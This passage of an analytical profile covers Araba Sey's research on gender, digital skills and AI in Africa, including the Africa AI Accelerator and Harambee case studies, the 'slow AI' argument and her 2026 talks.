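Sey returned to EQUALS as one of four section editors of its second research report, published in July 2025. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) led the work, which has 33 authors. Moon Choi, the editor-in-chief, writes in *Evidence to Impact* that the 2019 volume laid the conceptual foundation and the new one focuses on putting it into practice. The new report's four sections cover digital skills, inclusion and education, the digital economy, and AI and cybersecurity.

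The new report devotes much more space to AI and online security than the first did, with case studies on the victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) and on AI policy in South-East Asia. Another case study covers women's civil society organisations in the same region, which depend on digital tools but often have little technical support. Over half of those surveyed had basic protections such as staff training, but fewer than half felt confident that they could recover from a cyberattack, according to United Nations University's *UNU Macau Researchers Contribute to EQUALS Research Report 2025*. A chapter on India and Sri Lanka found that women and men there had fairly equal access to the internet but used it differently, which supports the earlier argument that access is not enough.

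The report also tries to fill a gap that *Taking Stock* had pointed out: nobody had yet assessed whether coding schools, bootcamps and similar schemes made digital skills more equal. Its first chapter describes Her Digital Skills, an EQUALS training and mentoring programme. According to the chapter, too many women finish digital training but can't use it in formal employment because of social barriers. It recommends courses that challenge the norms behind those barriers, use local examples and are held somewhere the community accepts, such as a library or school.

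This is sensible advice, but three of the chapter's four authors come from organisations that co-founded the programme, so the evidence has the same weakness as bootcamp providers' accounts of their own courses. The programme has pledged to offer free training and mentoring to one million women and girls by 2026. Given the chapter's observations about employment, it would be useful to count how many participants find work that uses the training.

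## AI, skills and development: Research ICT Africa and the work that followed (2020 to 2026)

Sey joined Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, as a principal researcher, according to its announcement *RIA welcomes Araba Sey, as principal researcher*. She published a brief on gender and AI in October 2020. In July 2021, she and her colleague Oarabile Mudongo published a much longer study of AI training and the use of AI in job placement.

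She later returned to the University of Washington as a principal research scientist while holding a senior research fellowship at Research ICT Africa. At Washington, she worked on gender equality in science and technology education and, at the Ocean Nexus Center, on fairness in decisions about the sea. By November 2024, she was back at Research ICT Africa as deputy director, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *The Future of Education* (2024).

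Sey has since stepped down as Deputy Director. Research ICT Africa's undated announcement, *Naila Govan-Vassen promoted to Deputy Director*, says that Govan-Vassen, her successor, has been at the organisation for seven years. Govan-Vassen joined in 2019, so the announcement probably dates from around 2026. In January 2026, Sey spent two weeks at the University of Edinburgh on a visit funded by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, and by March she was an associate of the institute.

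### The Africa AI Accelerator

IDRC paid for the 2021 study. Sey and Mudongo first searched online for programmes in Africa that taught AI skills or used AI to help people find jobs. They found 31 in seven countries, mostly run by companies or by universities and colleges in southern and eastern Africa. They did not check individual university courses in detail, so the true number was certainly higher. They then examined two programmes closely, one that trained people to build AI products and one that used AI to place people in work.

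The first was the Africa AI Accelerator, based in Ghana. An accelerator gives selected people or start-ups training, mentoring and often money for a limited time. This free six-month programme ended with pitches to investors. Ghana Tech Lab, a joint venture of two Ghanaian business-support organisations, ran it with the German development agency GIZ, and IBM provided the technical training.

The accelerator's first intake, in August 2020, consisted of 11 start-ups, three each from Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda, and two from South Africa. Their products included a personal finance app, an information system for fish farmers and a cervical cancer testing service. To apply for the training, companies had to have been in business for at least a year.

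Sey and Mudongo expected the programme to favour people who were already fairly well off. Founders had to be available for every session and meet at least one of several conditions, such as having an AI product, a detailed plan for one, or early customers and revenue. On social media, people interested in the lab's other courses asked about the cost of transport, clashes with work or school, and whether the courses would come to their region. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests on the entry rules and these comments, and the study has no figures on the founders' incomes or education.

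It does report that 15 of the 22 founders were men, although six of the 11 companies had at least one female founder. Sey and Mudongo give the share of applicants with a female founder as "33% (17 out of 34)", but 17 out of 34 is half. Whichever number is wrong, companies with a female founder were at least as likely to be selected as the others. The imbalance therefore seems to have arisen before the selection, in who starts an AI company and who applies.

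Sey and Mudongo also doubted that the products would reach poor people. Only about 35% of Ghanaians owned a smartphone, with ownership at 66% among people with at least a secondary education and 25% among everyone else. Diagnosify, one of the Ghanaian start-ups, offered to diagnose skin diseases by app and connect users with dermatologists, of whom Ghana had only 25. Sey and Mudongo point out that this service would be most useful to people who could pay for treatment. Diagnosify and the finance start-up, Xpendly, both collected personal data, but neither had a privacy policy that visitors to its website could read.

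The accelerator's connection with government was weak, even though Ghana Tech Lab's core funding came from e-Transform, a $97 million World Bank-funded programme meant largely to improve public services. Sey and Mudongo write that none of the start-ups' products had a direct use in public institutions. This is a slight overstatement, since their own table lists a South African pest-management company that sells to governments. But the accelerator was not designed to produce tools for the public sector, as one of its managers said in an interview.

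Sey and Mudongo suggest that money spent on universities might achieve more in the long run, because universities train many more people each year and can also teach research and AI governance. They cite a finding that companies in accelerators and similar programmes attract 23% more investment than other companies. But these programmes pick promising companies that might have raised more money anyway, so the finding doesn't show that the programmes work. The study also has no figures on what it costs a university to train someone who goes on to work in AI. Sey and Mudongo call for research on this comparison.

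### Harambee and the use of home addresses

The second case was the Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, a South African non-profit that prepares unemployed young people for work and matches them with employers. In early 2021, about 32% of South Africans aged 15 to 24 were not in work, education or training. Harambee had been in contact with over a million young people, and about 240,000 had found work, though Sey and Mudongo note that they would need to know how good the jobs were and how long they lasted. AI can't account for much of this result, because Harambee had used machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) only in limited tests.

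One test was meant to get more people to accept invitations to introductory workshops. In the software's analysis, acceptance depended most on where the person lived, how far ahead the invitation came and how recently Harambee had been in touch. Three days' notice worked best. Harambee changed its invitation policy, and the acceptance rate rose from 2% to about 25%, according to a confidential document that it gave Sey and Mudongo.

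The higher acceptance rate may not mean that more people attended, because the new policy also took location into account. If Harambee stopped inviting people who lived far away, the rate would rise even if attendance didn't. The study doesn't report how many people attended before and after the change, or whether fewer invitations went to remote areas.

In another test, Harambee used location to match people to jobs, because taxi fares can take a large part of a low wage and high fares are a strong sign that someone will drop out. Harambee had been estimating fares from straight-line distances, which was inaccurate because most people travel by informal taxi. It therefore surveyed 15,000 candidates about their actual journeys and built a model of fares along the routes taxis take.

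Sey and Mudongo worry that using home location in hiring can perpetuate the effects of apartheid. Apartheid planners deliberately put marginalised people in remote areas, far from jobs and schools, and the effects persist. Suppose two equally able people apply for a job in the city that pays 200 rand a day. One lives nearby and spends 20 rand on fares, while the other lives in a distant township and spends 80. A system trained on the records of earlier workers may predict that the second applicant is more likely to leave and rank that person lower, reproducing apartheid's geographic divisions even though it has no information about race.

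The harm can also reinforce itself. Rural people have held fewer formal jobs, so they are scarce in the records used to train the software. If it gives them unfairly low scores, Harambee places fewer of them, and they remain scarce in the next set of records. Nobody discovers the mistake because people with low scores don't get the jobs in which they could show that the scores were wrong.

These two problems need different remedies. If the software underrates rural applicants because its data includes too few of them, Harambee could place some who scored badly and see how they do. But if high fares do make people leave, the prediction is accurate and better data won't make it fair. An employer or the government would have to help with the fare. The fare model can also help the applicant from the township if Harambee uses it to find that person a job closer to home, but it does harm when an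 employer uses it to choose between the two applicants.

Harambee had several safeguards:

- The software made recommendations, and a person chose the candidates.
- A group of staff checked each algorithm before use, running simulations to see how many women and rural people it would select.
- When staff found that a measure of personal drive favoured men, they removed it and corrected the algorithm.
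- Harambee had found that school results were poor predictors of performance at work, so it developed its own tests of learning ability.
- It deliberately added signs of exclusion to its matching, to help people whom employers usually overlook.

These are better precautions than many employers take, and women made up two-thirds of Harambee's placements. But the study relies mainly on Harambee's own staff and documents for its account of the precautions, and gives no comparable figure for rural applicants. Having a person make the final choice is also weaker protection than it seems, because if the software recommends 20 people out of 1,000, that person may never look at the other 980. Sey and Mudongo ask whether candidates could find out why they scored badly and challenge the result, and suggest that Harambee add ways to do so.

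### "Acceleration" and slow AI

Both organisations call themselves accelerators, a word Sey and Mudongo find revealing. In their view, computers, the internet and mobile phones have on balance not brought the leapfrogging that enthusiasts promised. They see this hope returning in a narrower form, with AI expected to speed up hiring and start-ups expected to solve social problems faster. They argue that without enough skilled people or adequate rules, rapid adoption is likely to widen existing inequalities.

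The name alone is weak evidence, because "accelerator" is a standard business term for a programme that helps companies grow quickly. Government policy is better evidence for their reading. Ghana's 2003 technology policy was called "ICT for Accelerated Development", and its later policies increasingly emphasised technology start-ups.

As an alternative, Sey and Mudongo propose slow AI, the gradual introduction of AI so that skills and rules can be in place first. They take the phrase from a 2021 blog post by Kozlowska, who wrote that "sometimes ethical AI means slow AI". They cite Harambee as an example because it limited AI to tests and left decisions to people.

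However, Harambee's caution was only partly a choice. Its staff said they struggled to recruit and keep data scientists who understood both the methods and the South African labour market, and Sey and Mudongo report that this shortage held back fully automated systems. Still, Harambee's example shows that an organisation can learn something useful from AI without letting it make decisions.

"Slow" also has at least two other meanings in the study. One is training people through universities instead of short courses, as in the warning Sey drew from her earlier work on bootcamps. Another is waiting for laws and institutions before promoting AI widely. Harambee's experience provides little evidence about either. A country could train people as fast as possible and still forbid employers to let software reject applicants.

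Their recommendations mostly concern what should happen before and around the use of AI:

- Governments should direct the programmes they fund towards public services, and train officials to use and govern AI.
- They should publish data on where AI is in use, especially in the public sector, and on what protects people from harm.
- Anyone planning to introduce or promote AI should first assess the social and economic risks.
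- Training programmes should teach governance, ethics and cybersecurity as well as technical skills.
- Governments should spend money on reducing inequality, for example through better schools, and should not expect private companies to lead national development.

The Harambee case most directly supports the recommendation on risk assessment. Before the new policy began, an assessor could have asked who would receive fewer invitations. The advice to invest in schools is sensible whether or not a country adopts AI, but it gives a ministry no measure of how good the schools must be before AI is safe to use.

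Sey and Mudongo acknowledge the study's limits. They relied mostly on public information, with a few interviews and emails, and did not manage to interview public officials. Private organisations like to publicise their work, so the lack of public-sector examples may partly reflect the method. The accelerator had also only just finished with its first intake. The study is useful for identifying ways that AI programmes can go wrong, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

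### The cost of waiting

The main objection to slow AI is that waiting also harms people. Ghana has only 25 dermatologists, so most Ghanaians with a skin disease don't have the option of seeing a specialist instead of using an app. An imperfect app might be much better than no advice, even if some of its users can't afford the best treatment. A government that delays the app until every safeguard is ready withholds its benefits from people while protecting them from its mistakes.

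Delay may also leave African countries dependent on technology from abroad. People can use foreign AI products whether or not their government has a plan, so a slow national policy may hold back local companies more than it slows the use of AI. The organisers of a March 2026 conference panel, Africa HBS Club's *Owning the AI Transition* (2026), wanted Africa to develop its own computing power and talent so that it would not be a "passive recipient of technology built elsewhere". The Ghanaian accelerator already depended on IBM's platform for its technical training. Skills and rules also come partly from experience, and regulators who have never dealt with a working AI system may not know what to regulate.

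Recent evidence suggests that training is falling behind demand. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) surveyed people at universities and in industry in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged over 2.5 for belief that AI would shape their field within ten years, but only 1.43 for taking part in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for other AI activities. The obstacles included cost, poor infrastructure and weak communication.

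The survey had only 156 responses, nearly 58% of them from Ghana, and the researchers recruited through university networks, so it can't represent five countries. According to the abstract, most people who thought their AI courses were very relevant to industry felt well prepared for jobs, but in the detailed results only 28% of that group agreed that they were prepared, while 41% were neutral and 22% disagreed.

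These findings support teaching AI skills faster, which Sey and Mudongo could accept, since they want more investment in universities. But they don't show that employers or ministries should use AI faster. Some of the enthusiasm also closely resembles the acceleration that Sey and Mudongo criticised. For example, UNDP's *Africa Takes Off with AI* (2026) describes a meeting of over 480 participants on the theme of a continent "taking off".

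Slow AI is therefore easiest to defend when it is limited to particular uses. Caution makes most sense where someone could lose a job or a loan because of an AI system and has no easy way to appeal. It makes much less sense for teaching students, or for a tool that people can freely ignore. Sey and Mudongo wrote only that AI for development "sometimes" means slow AI, which allows for this distinction, but they did not specify which uses should wait.

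### Disinformation

Sey's next publication at Research ICT Africa was about countering false information, a field in which governments had often acted too hastily. For *Responses To Information Disorders*, Shilongo, Hlomani and Sey (2022) drew on interviews, mainly with civil society groups in sub-Saharan Africa. They found that governments could use vague laws against "fake news" to silence critics, and that social media companies put less effort into moderating content in Africa than elsewhere. Only 21 of the African Union's 55 members had laws giving people access to official information, according to a 2017 source they cite. They recommend that governments pass and enforce such laws, educate politicians about the internet and support independent fact-checkers. Civil society groups are well placed to describe the harm done by bad laws because they are often the targets, but the brief has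 little on how officials see the problem. In February 2026, African judges, regulators and police officers at a meeting convened by CIPESA (2026) were still discussing how to stop real harm without punishing protected speech.

### Education and the 2026 talks

In her most recent talks, Sey has returned to the difference between what people promise a technology will do and what it does. In November 2024, she spoke on an Edinburgh panel about AI in education. The organisers described AI as the latest in a long line of supposed "disruptors" of education, and asked who was leading the discussion and whether the proposed futures were desirable.

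Sey gave an online seminar on 22 January 2026, during her Edinburgh visit. According to the abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *Connections and disconnections in technological visions for development in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026), she drew on a study of digital skills training for young people in a Ghanaian community. She asked whether governments and companies act on their grand plans for technology, and how policy, schools and the community help or hinder them.

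She went further in Singapore on 18 March. The abstract in Nanyang Technological University's *The rhetoric and reality of digital transformation for development* (2026) calls AI "only the latest in a steady series of technological panaceas" for uneven development. Earlier technologies had mixed results at best in promoting inclusion and distributing economic opportunity fairly, and Sey sees signs that AI is repeating the pattern. Her case study was about how gaps between rhetoric and reality in families, education and policy hold women and girls back.

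Sey mostly discusses how some people can be harmed when organisations use AI, through biased decisions, exclusion, invasion of privacy, surveillance and wider inequality. The 2021 study also mentions job losses and cybercrime. Neither that study nor the abstracts of her 2026 talks mention people losing control of AI systems.

Her comparison with earlier technologies would hold even if AI did everything its developers promise, because it could still benefit mainly people with money, education and a good connection. But "panacea" is a very high standard, and a technology can fail to make a society more equal and still leave many poor people better off. Mobile phones did not end poverty in Ghana, yet they helped the Prampram fishermen find fish and customers.

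If the main obstacles for women and girls lie in families, schools and policy, as the Singapore abstract suggests, slow AI will help them only if someone uses the extra time to remove those obstacles.
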